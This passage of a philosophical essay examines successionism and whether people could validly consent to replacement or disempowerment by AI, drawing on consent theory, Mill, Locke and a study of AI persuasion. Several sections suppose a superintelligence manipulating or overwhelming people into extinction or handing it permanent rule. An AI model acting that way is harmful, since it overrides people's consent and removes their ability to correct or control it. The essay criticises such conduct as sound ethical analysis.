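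This is a useful correction to the vocabulary. Torres also argues that ordinary humans could not last beside posthumans, who would find them useless and in the way. On that argument, anyone who welcomes posthumans is in effect welcoming human extinction, even if they say the two should coexist. Lowenstein's reasoning about horses is similar, but the parallel is weaker here because posthumans who had once been human might have human parents, friends and memories, while tractors had no such ties to horses. Torres may be right that coexistence would be fragile, but people who sincerely want it are not pro-extinctionists merely because they have underestimated the danger.

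### Why the view spreads

Kulveit explains successionism's appeal in a way that doesn't depend on whether it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet nearly everyone wants to think of themselves as good. Progress in AI also threatens to make people's skills obsolete and unsettles the familiar belief that technology makes life better. Ideas that relieve this discomfort tend to spread. A person who comes to believe that AI is humanity's rightful heir can keep doing the same work and see it as heroic.

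People already know many stories about human cruelty, and most educated people admire the campaigns that extended moral concern to groups earlier generations had despised. Someone who combines these ideas can easily conclude that defending humanity is a kind of bigotry. Kulveit adds that chatbots may now help spread softer versions of this belief, such as talk of a partnership between humans and AI.

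One commenter objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit largely accepted the second point. But the explanation does predict that successionism should be more common the closer people are to building advanced AI. A survey that found it just as common among people in unrelated professions would be evidence against the explanation. Even if the prediction came true, successionism could still be correct, because true beliefs can also be comforting. The charge of speciesism therefore needs a separate answer.

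### What the charge of speciesism establishes

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight only because of its species. Suppose a conscious machine and a person are in equally severe pain, and a doctor has one dose of a treatment that would work on either. If she dismisses the machine's pain because it isn't human, the charge of speciesism is fair.

People can refuse to be replaced by machines without being speciesist. Someone can give a machine's pain as much weight as a person's and still deny that machines are entitled to the Earth. Likewise, your neighbour's interests matter as much as yours, but you don't owe him your house. The charge of speciesism is even weaker against a decision not to build successors in the first place, since a machine that nobody builds has no interests to neglect.

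The successionist needs a stronger premise than equal consideration to justify replacement. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* discusses how familiar ethical and scientific ideas can combine to produce alarming results. One of its examples is the principle that the moral concern we owe to a being is proportional to its capacity for experience. If a machine had 1,000 times a person's capacity, it would count for as much as 1,000 people, and a rule of maximising total moral value would require 999 people to die to save it. That sacrifice depends on the maximising rule, which a person can reject without any prejudice about species.

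### Williams and the benevolent aliens

Bernard Williams defended loyalty to human beings in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death. Finneron-Burns borrows his idea that humans can matter especially to one another without mattering to the cosmos. Williams thought the universe has no point of view, so people need no higher authority to approve of this loyalty.

Williams imagined fair-minded, reasonable and extremely benevolent aliens coming to Earth. They have been far more successful than we have at running peaceful societies, and have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble. They therefore propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams asked whether opponents of speciesism would want people to join the aliens on principle, and not merely because resistance was hopeless. He thought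 the only question left at that point was "Which side are you on?"

The case fits AI unusually well because a benevolent superintelligence might make much the same offer. It removes the fear of cruelty and leaves the objection that somebody else would decide what human life should be like. It is less convincing as an argument against all interference, because many people would be grateful if the aliens had come only to stop a genocide.

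Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to popularise the idea of speciesism, replied that "which side are you on?" is what people ask in wars and ethnic conflicts when they want others to stop thinking. He is right that people often use the question this way, but that doesn't refute Williams's claim that being human can be a reason in its own right. Williams did not say that loyalty settles everything, and he accepted that people can care about animals from a human point of view.

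### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen gave a reason for preserving humanity that doesn't depend on species. Cohen was a socialist, but *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) defends one conservative idea, that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. If a museum could scrape down a good painting and reuse the canvas for a slightly better one, most people would think it should leave the painting alone. Someone who sees no loss in the exchange cares about how much value there is and treats the painting as a mere container for it.

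Cohen also described a more personal kind of valuing, in which a thing matters to someone because of its place in their life. He valued an old eraser this way and would not have wanted to exchange it for a better one.

Both kinds of valuing are relevant to AI. Humanity, with its languages, friendships and ongoing debates, is a valuable thing that already exists, while Shiller's happier beings are only possible. That is a reason not to replace humanity, and it can't be speciesist because it applies whatever the existing thing is made of. If valuable conscious machines came to exist, it would also be a reason not to delete them to make way for a better model.

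Cohen did not think we should always preserve existing value, and he did not want to conserve injustice. In the earlier example, where machines produce eight times as much welfare from the same resources, a defender of humanity who accepted the comparison would have to give human welfare more than eight times its ordinary weight. Cohen would probably have objected to framing the question that way, because he denied that we should see people and things as means of producing total value. But he gave no rule for how large an improvement must be to justify a loss.

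Everyone alive today will die, and in 150 years humanity will consist of entirely different people, so it is also unclear what exactly people would be keeping. Humanity continues more like an orchestra, which outlasts its players because each generation trains the next. Cohen's reason supports keeping that succession going, and it counts against sudden transformation as well as replacement by machines.

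### Love of one's own kind

In *why i am not a successionist*, AI researcher Nina Panickssery opposes successionism because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. But she would not have her family killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. If human extinction were certain anyway, she could understand taking comfort in the survival of other beings. She rejects the successionist's refusal to give any weight to a preference for one's own kind.

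She describes this preference as hardwired by biology, which explains it but doesn't justify it. Evolution may also have inclined people to distrust strangers. She therefore still needs to answer Sauchelli's question of why kinship should guide policy. The comparison with families is the best available answer, because nearly everyone accepts some partiality towards relatives, and a world where parents cared equally about all children would probably be colder. But people accept this partiality only within limits, so a father who may spend his savings on his son's operation still may not steal another child's kidney for it.

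Within those limits, love of one's own kind allows people to refuse to give up their lives, their children and their say over the future, but it doesn't allow them to torment or enslave conscious machines.

### Whether this loyalty resembles racism

A racist could apply Panickssery's words to his own race, and some racists do claim to be defending their race against replacement. If love of one's own kind excuses favoring humanity, it's fair to ask why it doesn't also excuse racism.

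Williams answered that racists rarely give race alone as a reason. They need something that looks relevant, so they say that the people they despise are lazy or dangerous, and these claims turn out to be false. People who say "she's a human being" don't usually feel the need to add anything. This is a perceptive observation about how people talk, but it wouldn't trouble a racist who openly gave race as the only reason.

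People who decline to build an artificial successor take nothing from anybody, which for now is enough to distinguish their preference from a racist's. A racist who wants to keep his country for his own race has to exclude or subordinate people who already exist and have as good a claim to live and raise children as he has.

This answer to the charge of speciesism would be weaker if conscious machines existed in large numbers and wanted to make more of their kind. Keeping humans in the majority might then mean restricting beings who had done nothing wrong, which would look uncomfortably like the prejudice the charge alleges. This is a good reason to think hard before creating such machines, because once they exist, people might have to choose between treating them unjustly and accepting a smaller place in the world.

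### Whether it reduces to the right of the stronger

If humans may favor their own kind, presumably machines may too. Loyalty would then give each side a reason to fight for itself, and the stronger would win. A critic could add that people are relying on their present strength and will have no grounds for complaint once they lose it.

This confuses a right to refuse with a right to take. You may keep both your kidneys because you care about your own life, even if a stranger would benefit more from one of them. The stranger may keep his for the same reason, but neither of you may take the other's by force. If people may refuse to be replaced on these grounds, a superintelligent machine would wrong them by replacing them against their will, however strong it was. Verdon's argument offers no such protection, since he holds that nature favors whatever captures the most energy.

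The right to refuse replacement protects only what people can reasonably claim as theirs. That includes their bodies, their families and a fair part of the Earth, but probably not the rest of the galaxy, where nobody has ever lived. If there were conscious machines with interests of their own, loyalty to humanity could not settle how humans and machines should divide resources that neither yet had. They would need terms that both had reason to accept.

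## What a person's valid consent would require

People who have the right to refuse to be replaced also have the right to agree to it. For example, a surgeon who removes your kidney does you no wrong if you agreed to give it to your sister. Agreement could likewise keep replacement from wronging someone, but only if it was valid, and much of what looks like agreement is not valid.

### The conditions of valid consent

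Most modern thinking about valid consent comes from medicine. In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted German doctors who had experimented on prisoners, and set out ten conditions for research on human beings, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first requires voluntary consent from people who have the legal capacity to give it, know enough to decide, and are under no force, fraud or duress. Another allows them to end the experiment if they feel unable to go on.

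Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), describe informed consent as autonomous authorisation. The patient doesn't merely go along with the surgeon's plan. She gives him a permission that he would otherwise lack. Writers divide up the conditions in different ways, but for replacement it helps to separate four:

- Competence: the person can understand the facts, see how they apply to her, weigh them and express a choice.
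- Information: she knows what will happen, the main risks and the alternatives, including doing nothing.
- Voluntariness: nobody gets her agreement by coercion or manipulation.
- Ability to refuse: she could say no at a bearable cost, and saying no would make a difference.

A person can accept a situation voluntarily without being able to refuse it. The philosopher John Locke described a man who wakes in a locked room with a friend he has longed to see, and is glad to stay. He stays voluntarily, but he could not have left. People who were content to be ruled by machines, but had no power to reject that rule, would be in the same position.

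Competence depends on the decision. A confused patient may be able to choose her lunch but not an operation. It does not require matching the other party's ability, since an ordinary adult can validly hire a lawyer who knows far more law than she does. A superintelligence's greater ability would therefore not by itself make people incompetent to deal with it. The gap would still matter because it would make them easier to deceive or manipulate, which threatens the other conditions for valid consent.

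### Express, tacit and hypothetical consent

A person gives express consent by signing a form or saying yes, and tacit consent by acting in a certain way or keeping silent. Hypothetical consent is the consent people would have given if asked.

Locke relied on tacit consent in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) to explain why people who have never promised to obey a government must still do so. He thought that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory, even by "barely travelling freely on the highway", consents to its laws. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave. Hume argued that saying the peasant consents by staying is like saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by remaining aboard, when he could leave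 only by jumping into the ocean and drowning.

Hume's objection doesn't rule out all tacit consent. If the chair of a committee proposes moving a meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections and waits, the members' silence is consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons uses an example of this kind in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) to work out when silence counts as consent. People must know that their silence will mean yes, they must have a definite time and a reasonable way to object, and objecting must not do them too much harm.

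Hypothetical consent is useful when nobody can ask the person. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger because nearly anyone in that state would want it. But if the stranger wakes up and refuses, the surgeon can't go ahead on the grounds that a more sensible patient would have agreed.

Ronald Dworkin argued in a 1973 essay on John Rawls that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Rawls's theory of justice asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. In Dworkin's example, he would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday does not entitle you to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

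Imagined agreement does not give permission to replace people who are awake and can be asked. Perhaps they would accept replacement if they understood how good the result would be. But then the argument for replacement rests on the quality of the result, and their imagined agreement adds nothing to it.

### Whether using AI products is consent

A more common claim is that people have already consented by using AI. Hundreds of millions of people voluntarily talk to chatbots every week, and many pay for it.

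People's use of AI products shows that they find them worth having, which counts against the claim that the public wants nothing to do with AI. But as tacit consent to replacement, it fails nearly all of Simmons's tests. No company has announced that signing up will count as consent, there is no deadline for objecting, and closing an account does not change what the company builds next.

The agreement would also cover too little. A bus passenger agrees to pay the fare and behave himself, but not to let the company demolish his house for a new depot, even if his fares help pay for the demolition. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct her spelling has given even less consent to what a developer might do with a superintelligence, and people who have never used a chatbot have given none.

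Accepting terms of service would not be enough. Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?* imagines a digital double of you that gives interviews and endorses products, with your supposed permission buried in terms you clicked through. That click is poor evidence that you consented to the use of your face, and far worse evidence that you consented to the end of human control. Medical researchers face a milder form of the problem. According to Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, long, jargon-filled consent forms have left study participants under-informed for years, and researchers have responded with aids such as explanatory videos.

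Refusing is also getting harder. Data & Society notes that a person can turn off location tracking on social media but not in a ride-hailing app. She could give up her smartphone altogether, but she might lose touch with her community. Her position is a milder version of that of Hume's passenger, who could leave the ship only by jumping into the sea. AI is still easier to avoid than a smartphone, but an office worker whose colleagues all use it may have little choice.

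Some critics go further and object that AI companies released chatbots without asking the public's permission. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic did so while predicting that AI would take everyone's job. This objection asks too much of companies releasing chatbots, because a firm does not normally need the public's permission to sell something that others can ignore. The objection is much stronger against a project that would change the lives of people who want no part in it.

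### Childlessness and honest argument

Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children, and humanity dies out when the last of them dies of old age. Each person's decision can meet all four conditions. No one owes it to anyone else to have children, so no one needs another person's permission either.

Each person, however, has consented only to her own childlessness, and may have assumed that other people would keep having children. If all eight billion people reasoned this way, humanity would end without anyone having agreed to it. To consent to extinction, each person would also need to know that everyone else was making the same choice. Those who would have had children if they had known this have a reason to regret the result, even though nobody has wronged them.

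Now suppose that a superintelligence brings the decision about, in Torres's version by persuading everyone to accept an argument by the philosopher David Benatar. Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. So if a person never exists, the absence of their pain is good and the absence of their pleasure is not bad. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, and people who agreed with him would stop having children.

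Persuading someone with good reasons doesn't make her decision less voluntary. A doctor who persuades a reluctant patient to get vaccinated by showing her the evidence treats her as someone who can think. If the AI's argument is sound, and people understand it and remain free to reject it, their consent meets every condition for validity.

People would need some way to tell a sound argument from a bad one. Philosophers still dispute Benatar's asymmetry, and a persuader much cleverer than its audience might make a bad argument for it look as good as a sound one. Convincing people would then be weak evidence that the persuader was right. The same applies to an AI that convinces people it is a worthy successor. People could give informed consent only if they could check the argument without relying on the AI, for example by having time to examine it and able opponents to attack it.

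### How persuasive AI already is

Current AI systems are already better than most people at changing minds, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes. They did not know which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

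| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

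The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people, since the total number of claims predicted how persuasive a group was better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with how much listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05).

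In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7p compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

When the researchers followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on donations. Unlike the experiments, this follow-up was not preregistered.

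These results do not show that an AI could persuade people to stop having children or give up political power. People hold those commitments much more deeply than most opinions about British policy, and the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. But an AI system outside the study could talk to the same people every day for years, and Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

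For consent, the result about accuracy matters more than the size of the effect, because if listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, feeling that they have learned a lot does not show that they are informed. The result about speed suggests that limiting how much an AI may say, and how fast, during a public decision on replacement could help by giving people time to check its claims. This would be only a partial remedy, since a slow AI would still argue about as well as a world-class debater.

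### Manipulation

Manipulation secures a person's agreement by bypassing her judgment, for example by exploiting her loneliness or asking her when she is most afraid. If a superintelligence used such methods to persuade everyone to have no children and let humanity die out, their consent would not be voluntary. If it also lied to them, their consent would not be informed either.

An AI that overwhelmed people with facts, as in Hackenburg's experiments, would be a borderline case of manipulation, because it would offer reasons but faster than anyone could weigh them. Tailoring the message to each person's weaknesses would be more clearly manipulative, but the evidence on how well it works is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study that found messages significantly more persuasive when AI had tailored them to people's psychological profiles, and another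 that found personalisation made only a small difference.

A manipulated person usually feels that she has made up her own mind, so asking people whether they consented freely would not establish that they did. Before the decision took effect, someone would have to examine how the AI had persuaded them.

### Poverty and adapted preferences

Suppose instead that people accept replacement because the alternative is poverty. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving its author's own views, suggests that companies run by AI might outcompete the rest. Business owners could then have to choose between replacement and poverty. They would expect to lose their businesses if they refused, even though nobody had threatened them.

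Bad alternatives don't always invalidate consent. A patient with a burst appendix agrees to surgery because she will probably die without it, and her consent is still valid. The surgeon did not cause her illness, and an operation is the best treatment anyone can offer. It would be different if he had caused her illness, or if he could easily cure her but would do so only in exchange for her house.

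Suppose a government offers $20,000 a year to anyone who permanently gives up the right to vote. A citizen with a good income can refuse, but one who has lost her job to a machine and has nothing else to live on cannot. If the government owes its citizens a basic living and could afford to pay her without the condition, the offer is a threat to withhold money it already owes her. Her agreement then fails the requirement that she be able to refuse, and probably also the requirement that it be voluntary.

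Market competition is harder to judge, because no single person sets the terms. Nobody threatens the owner who hands over her company. But if every owner faces the same pressure, their giving way doesn't show that any of them wanted a world run by machines. At most it shows that none could hold out alone. They might support a law that applied to all of them, even though each would give way without it.

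In the last case, people approve of replacement only after they get used to it. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that people form because their options are limited. Suppose AI systems take over government in 2050 against the wishes of most people, and by 2090 nine in ten are happy with the arrangement. Some may have learned that machines govern well, while others may have stopped wanting a say because they could not have one.

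Approval of this kind fails the last condition, because by the time people gave it, nobody could still refuse. It also can't authorise what happened in 2050, just as a patient's gratitude can't authorise an operation the surgeon performed against the patient's will. It might be a reason to leave the machines in charge after 2090, if people knew they could take their power back and chose not to. Offering to return that power would help show who approved because of what they had learned and who had merely adapted. But the offer would be a poor test if the machines had spent forty years shaping what people wanted.

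### Consenting to what nobody can predict

Yampolskiy objects more generally that developing superintelligence is an experiment on eight billion people, none of whom could give informed consent even if asked. To consent, they would have to understand what they were agreeing to, and he argues that nobody can predict or explain what a superintelligence would do.

He supports the premise about prediction with a short proof. If you could foresee every decision of a system more intelligent than you, you could make the same decisions yourself. You would then be at least as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption. The proof applies to particular decisions, but it doesn't rule out predicting outcomes. For example, you can predict that a chess champion will beat you even though you can't predict her moves.

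A natural reply is that people consent to uncertain surgery all the time. A patient needs to know the purpose of the operation, its main risks and what would happen without it, but not each movement of the scalpel. People also consent to risks that nobody can measure. In 2006 six healthy men in London took TGN1412, a drug that no person had taken before. All six became critically ill within hours, though they survived. Even so, people can sometimes consent to the first trial of a drug.

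Unpredictability alone doesn't make consent impossible, but it changes what an honest request for consent would have to include. A surgeon who has done an operation 1,000 times and lost 20 patients can tell the next one that the risk is about 2%. Nobody has such a record for superintelligence, and Cappelen and his co-authors use illustrative estimates ranging from 0.01% to 66%. A person who knew that experts disagreed this much could still accept the gamble, but the developer would have to tell her that the risk was unknown.

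Consent to a superintelligence would still differ from medical consent in two ways. After the London trial, an expert group recommended giving a risky new drug to one volunteer at a time, so that the rest can withdraw if something goes wrong. It may not be possible to try out a superintelligence on a few people first. Consent also covers only what the person has agreed to. A patient who agrees to lose her appendix has not agreed to lose a kidney, even if the surgeon thinks it best. To cover whatever a superintelligence might choose to do, a person would have to agree to all of it in advance, and it is doubtful whether anybody can validly do that.

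### Giving up self-rule for good

Philosophers have long argued over a similar question, whether people can sell themselves into slavery. Locke said they can't, because nobody can give away more power than he has. He thought people's lives belong to God, so they have no right to take their own lives and can't give a master that right. He allowed that people could sell themselves into "drudgery", since that kind of employer has no power to kill them. His argument is of little use to those who don't share his theology, or who think that a competent adult may choose to die.

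John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free". On his account, we let a man make his own choices, even foolish ones, because we respect his liberty. If he sells himself into slavery, he gives up all future use of that liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose.

One difficulty for Mill is that people often make irreversible choices. A man who has a vasectomy or gives away his fortune may be unable to undo it, and few people would forbid either choice. Mill can answer that these choices close off some options but leave the man free to decide how to live the rest of his life, while a slave can decide only whether to obey.

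Robert Nozick disagreed with both of them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he wrote that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. If people own themselves, they may transfer their rights. But he added that some things individuals may choose for themselves, "no one may choose for another". Even on the most permissive of these views, a person can give up only his own freedom.

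A benevolent AI would be a much kinder master than any slave owner, which weakens the comparison with slavery. It would be more like a guardian who managed your money, chose your work and could never be dismissed. Mill's argument still applies to such a guardian, because he objected to giving up all later choice, not to cruelty. It doesn't apply to someone who lets an AI run her affairs but can take them back next year, because she can still change her mind.

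A careful person would want to keep the right to cancel a handover. Suppose it has a 95% chance of making her life better by 20 units a year and a 5% chance of making it worse by 100 units a year. Over 40 years, a permanent handover has an expected value of 0.95 × 800 − 0.05 × 4,000 = 560 units. If she can cancel after one bad year, the expected value is 0.95 × 800 − 0.05 × 100 = 755 units. Anyone who asked her to make the handover permanent would need to offer her something worth at least the difference, 195 units.

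People sometimes bind themselves so that they can't act on a later change of mind. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. But he chose the danger and the remedy himself, and the sailors untied him once the ship had passed. A person who fears her own bad judgment could also ask an AI to hold her to a decision about money or drink. These cases give people a reason to bind themselves on particular matters for a time, but only a weak reason to give up every decision for ever.

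A right to cancel also does little for someone who can no longer use it. If she has forgotten how to manage her affairs, or if the AI controls the only means of dismissing it, a handover she formally has the right to revoke has become permanent in practice. For her consent to remain valid, she would have to renew it while she could still manage without the AI.

### Merging and uploading

A person has more authority over her own body and mind than over anything else, so transformation seems to be the form of replacement she could most easily consent to. If she wants to become a machine, it is hard to see who has the right to stop her.

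Some people want to merge with AI or have their brains uploaded. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2017 that merging with superintelligence was humanity's best chance of surviving it. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* reports that he has said he would love to have his brain uploaded, and that he has signed up with the company Nectome to have it done when he dies. An adult who understands that this might not work has the right to try it with his own brain.

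Being informed is the hardest condition of valid consent for uploading to meet. A surgeon would have to tell the patient that the procedure may destroy her brain, that the upload may not be conscious, and that philosophers disagree about whether even a conscious upload would be her. If people are living organisms, as animalism holds, the patient dies and the upload is something else with her memories. Her consent to uploading would then be consent to death, which may be valid, but only if she knows that death is a real possibility.

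Reports from earlier uploads would not help a patient learn whether she would survive uploading, even though patients usually learn about an operation from people who have already had it. An upload that remembered the patient's whole life would sincerely report that it was still her whether or not she had survived, and an unconscious copy might produce the same words.

The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a related difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Suppose you can become a vampire, and all your friends who have done it say they love it. You can't know what it is like until you become one, and then you will judge it with a vampire's preferences. Paul thinks a person can still choose rationally if she chooses in order to discover a new kind of life, rather than because she predicts she will enjoy it. Someone agreeing to be uploaded could probably say honestly, at most, that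 she wants to make that discovery.

Merging gradually avoids the sudden leap. The Nation points out that people already have pacemakers, cochlear implants and electrodes that ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. A patient could try an implant, see how she liked it and stop there. But a series of good choices can lead to an outcome nobody agreed to, as happened with the Tlaxcalans' alliance with Spain. The patient would need to be able to ask at each stage where the changes were leading, and still be enough like herself to object.

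She would also need to be able to stay as she was. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has warned that people who decline to upgrade themselves "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". If employers came to expect enhanced workers, someone might agree to an implant to avoid poverty, the same reason that others accept replacement. The Nation goes further and argues that technology companies mean to bring about the merger whether or not other people want it. Altman's remarks show that he hopes for and expects the merger, not that he plans to force it on anyone, but force would be unnecessary if people who refused lost their livelihood.

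Whoever owned the computer running an uploaded person could pause the upload, copy it or edit its preferences. If the upload objected to its treatment, the owner could restore an earlier version and adjust it until it agreed, making its consent worthless. A person considering uploading would have reason to ask for control of the computer, or at least for laws forbidding such changes.

She would also have to consider whether she or someone else would live with the result. If the upload is her, she has accepted these risks for herself. If it is someone else, she has agreed to create a person in a situation that person never chose, and she can't consent on that person's behalf.

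## Whether some people can consent for others

A person who agrees to be replaced can give up only what is hers. For consent alone to make replacing humanity legitimate, everyone else would have to agree too.

### Why unanimity is out of reach

About 8.2 billion people are alive. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, the expected number of refusals would be 8,200. For even a 50% chance that nobody refused, each person's chance of refusing would have to be about one in 12 billion, assuming people decided independently. A religion or a persuasive AI could sway millions at once, but the expected number would still be 8,200 if each person's chance of refusing stayed at one in a million.

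Even 8,200 people could undo a plan for extinction. If they kept having children and their numbers grew 1% a year, they would have 8.2 billion descendants in about 1,400 years.

Some people, such as newborns and people with advanced dementia, could not say whether they consent. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean drive visitors off with arrows, and no outsider speaks their language.

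Whether anyone may decide for dissenters depends on what the decision would take from them. Requiring unanimity gives everyone a veto, which would be absurd for many decisions. For example, a householder who could veto the town's sewer could hold out for a bribe. But a veto is normal when the decision would take something that belongs to the person who objects. Nobody may operate on a competent patient who refuses, no matter how many of her neighbours vote for it.

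People who want humanity to be replaced might ask why other people's refusal should be enough to prevent it. The usual answer is that supporters would lose an opportunity if replacement were blocked, while dissenters would lose something they already have if it went ahead. Supporters could also do much of what they want by themselves, such as having no children or trying to upload their minds.

### What a majority may decide

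The classic defenders of majority rule thought it needed unanimous agreement at the start. Locke held that people who form a political community agree to accept the majority's decisions, because otherwise their agreement would bind them to nothing. Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that majority voting "presupposes unanimity, on one occasion at least". Humanity as a whole has never unanimously agreed to majority rule.

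A more modern defence doesn't rely on an original agreement. People who live together have to settle some matters in common, such as which side of the road to drive on. Voting gives each of them an equal say, and the losers can try again at the next election. This argument would support voting on taxes on AI, limits on its use and trials of it in government. It applies less well to replacement, because people don't have to replace themselves, and after a vote for permanent disempowerment the losers might never get another election that mattered.

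Newfoundland came close to such a vote. In 1933 it was a self-governing dominion and nearly bankrupt, and its elected legislature agreed to suspend itself without a referendum. A British-appointed commission ruled from 1934. Britain had promised to restore self-government once the country could support itself and its people asked for it. In 1948 they voted instead to join Canada, by 52.3% to 47.7%. Nearly half the voters lost the independent country they wanted, but they kept their homes, could elect members of Canada's parliament, and could campaign to leave. People who lost a vote on permanent rule by machines would have no such power.

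A majority also may not take away certain rights. In 1943 the United States Supreme Court struck down a rule that made schoolchildren salute the flag, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote that fundamental rights "depend on the outcome of no elections". Killing a minority to make room for machines would violate the right to life, and sterilising them would violate their right to have children. The right to vote also matters because a majority has authority only if everyone has a say, so a majority that used one vote to end all meaningful voting would destroy the basis of its own authority. Germany's constitution accordingly forbids amending the principle of democracy.

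### Letting dissenters keep a share

Suppose 90% of people accept replacement and 10%, or 820 million, refuse. The majority might choose replacement only for itself and leave the dissenters a tenth of the land, where they could govern themselves and have as many children as they liked. Locke thought a person could take from what everyone held in common if "enough, and as good" remained for others. By that test, the division might be fair at the time.

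The Amish show that a community can refuse much of modern life and survive. About 400,000 of them live in North America, mostly without cars or mains electricity, and their numbers double roughly every 20 years. They have land and descendants, but they live under the protection of a state they could not resist. In 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, but it could have ruled against them.

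Dissenters living beside superintelligent machines would be in the same position. They could keep their land as long as the machines respected the boundary, but they would no longer have much influence over the world's future. Unless they could enforce the terms, they would be disempowered, which many of them had refused to accept.

If a plan for extinction respected dissenters, most of humanity would withdraw and the dissenters would remain. Transformation is the easiest to limit to people who consent, provided that those who stayed as they were could still earn a living and defend themselves.

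### Governments and a world vote

Locke denied that a legislature could give its law-making power to anyone else. The people had delegated that power, so "they who have it cannot pass it over to others". By this principle, Newfoundland's legislature exceeded its authority, and so would a parliament that permanently handed law-making to an AI system. A parliament could still let AI draft laws if its members were able to judge and reject them.

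A referendum would supply the authority that the legislature lacked, but basic rights would still limit what a majority could approve. A referendum also could not bind foreigners. If one country built a superintelligence with the approval of every citizen, people everywhere else might still have to live under it.

A worldwide vote would at least include them. About 2.4 billion people are under 18, which leaves 5.8 billion adults. If every adult voted, a bare majority would be 2.9 billion, or 35% of the people alive. At 60% turnout, it would be about 1.7 billion, or 21%. If countries voted instead, the winning side could represent even fewer people. Each of the United Nations' 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, and the 129 smallest, two-thirds of the members, contain less than a tenth of the world's population.

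Even if 99% of all adults had to agree to humanity's replacement, 58 million could still be against it. A higher threshold reduces the number of people who could be overruled, but each of them would lose just as much.

Somebody would also have to write the ballot question. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise the dominant approach to studying existential risk, which defines the danger by the loss of enormous future value. They argue that this definition rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share, and that it suits elites who are adding to the risk. A ballot that described replacement as a gain in total future welfare would have the same fault, because someone who cared mainly about her grandchildren or her religion would have to answer a question framed around other people's values.

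A world vote could forbid replacement more easily than authorise it, because a ban would disappoint the people in favour but would not take away their lives, votes or children.

### Children and later generations

Parents routinely make decisions for their children, but only within limits. The Supreme Court held in 1944 that parents may be free "to become martyrs themselves" but may not make martyrs of their children. Courts have often let doctors give a child a blood transfusion that the parents' religion forbids.

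Rousseau similarly argued that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, because "their liberty belongs to them". Until they are old enough to decide, their father may agree to terms for their safety and welfare, but he may not give them away irrevocably. By this reasoning, parents could let an AI system teach and look after their children, but they could not give up their children's right to a say as adults.

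Older children can also speak for themselves. In the Amish case, Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because only one of the three children had testified about her own wishes.

Thomas Paine extended this kind of argument to whole generations. In 1689 the English Parliament had promised that its members' descendants would obey "for ever", and Edmund Burke cited the promise a century later against the French Revolution. Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that every generation must be as free to act for itself as the ones before it, and called "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of tyrannies. He thought old laws keep their force because the living could repeal them and choose not to. Later generations could not repeal a permanent handover to AI, so their silence would not be consent.

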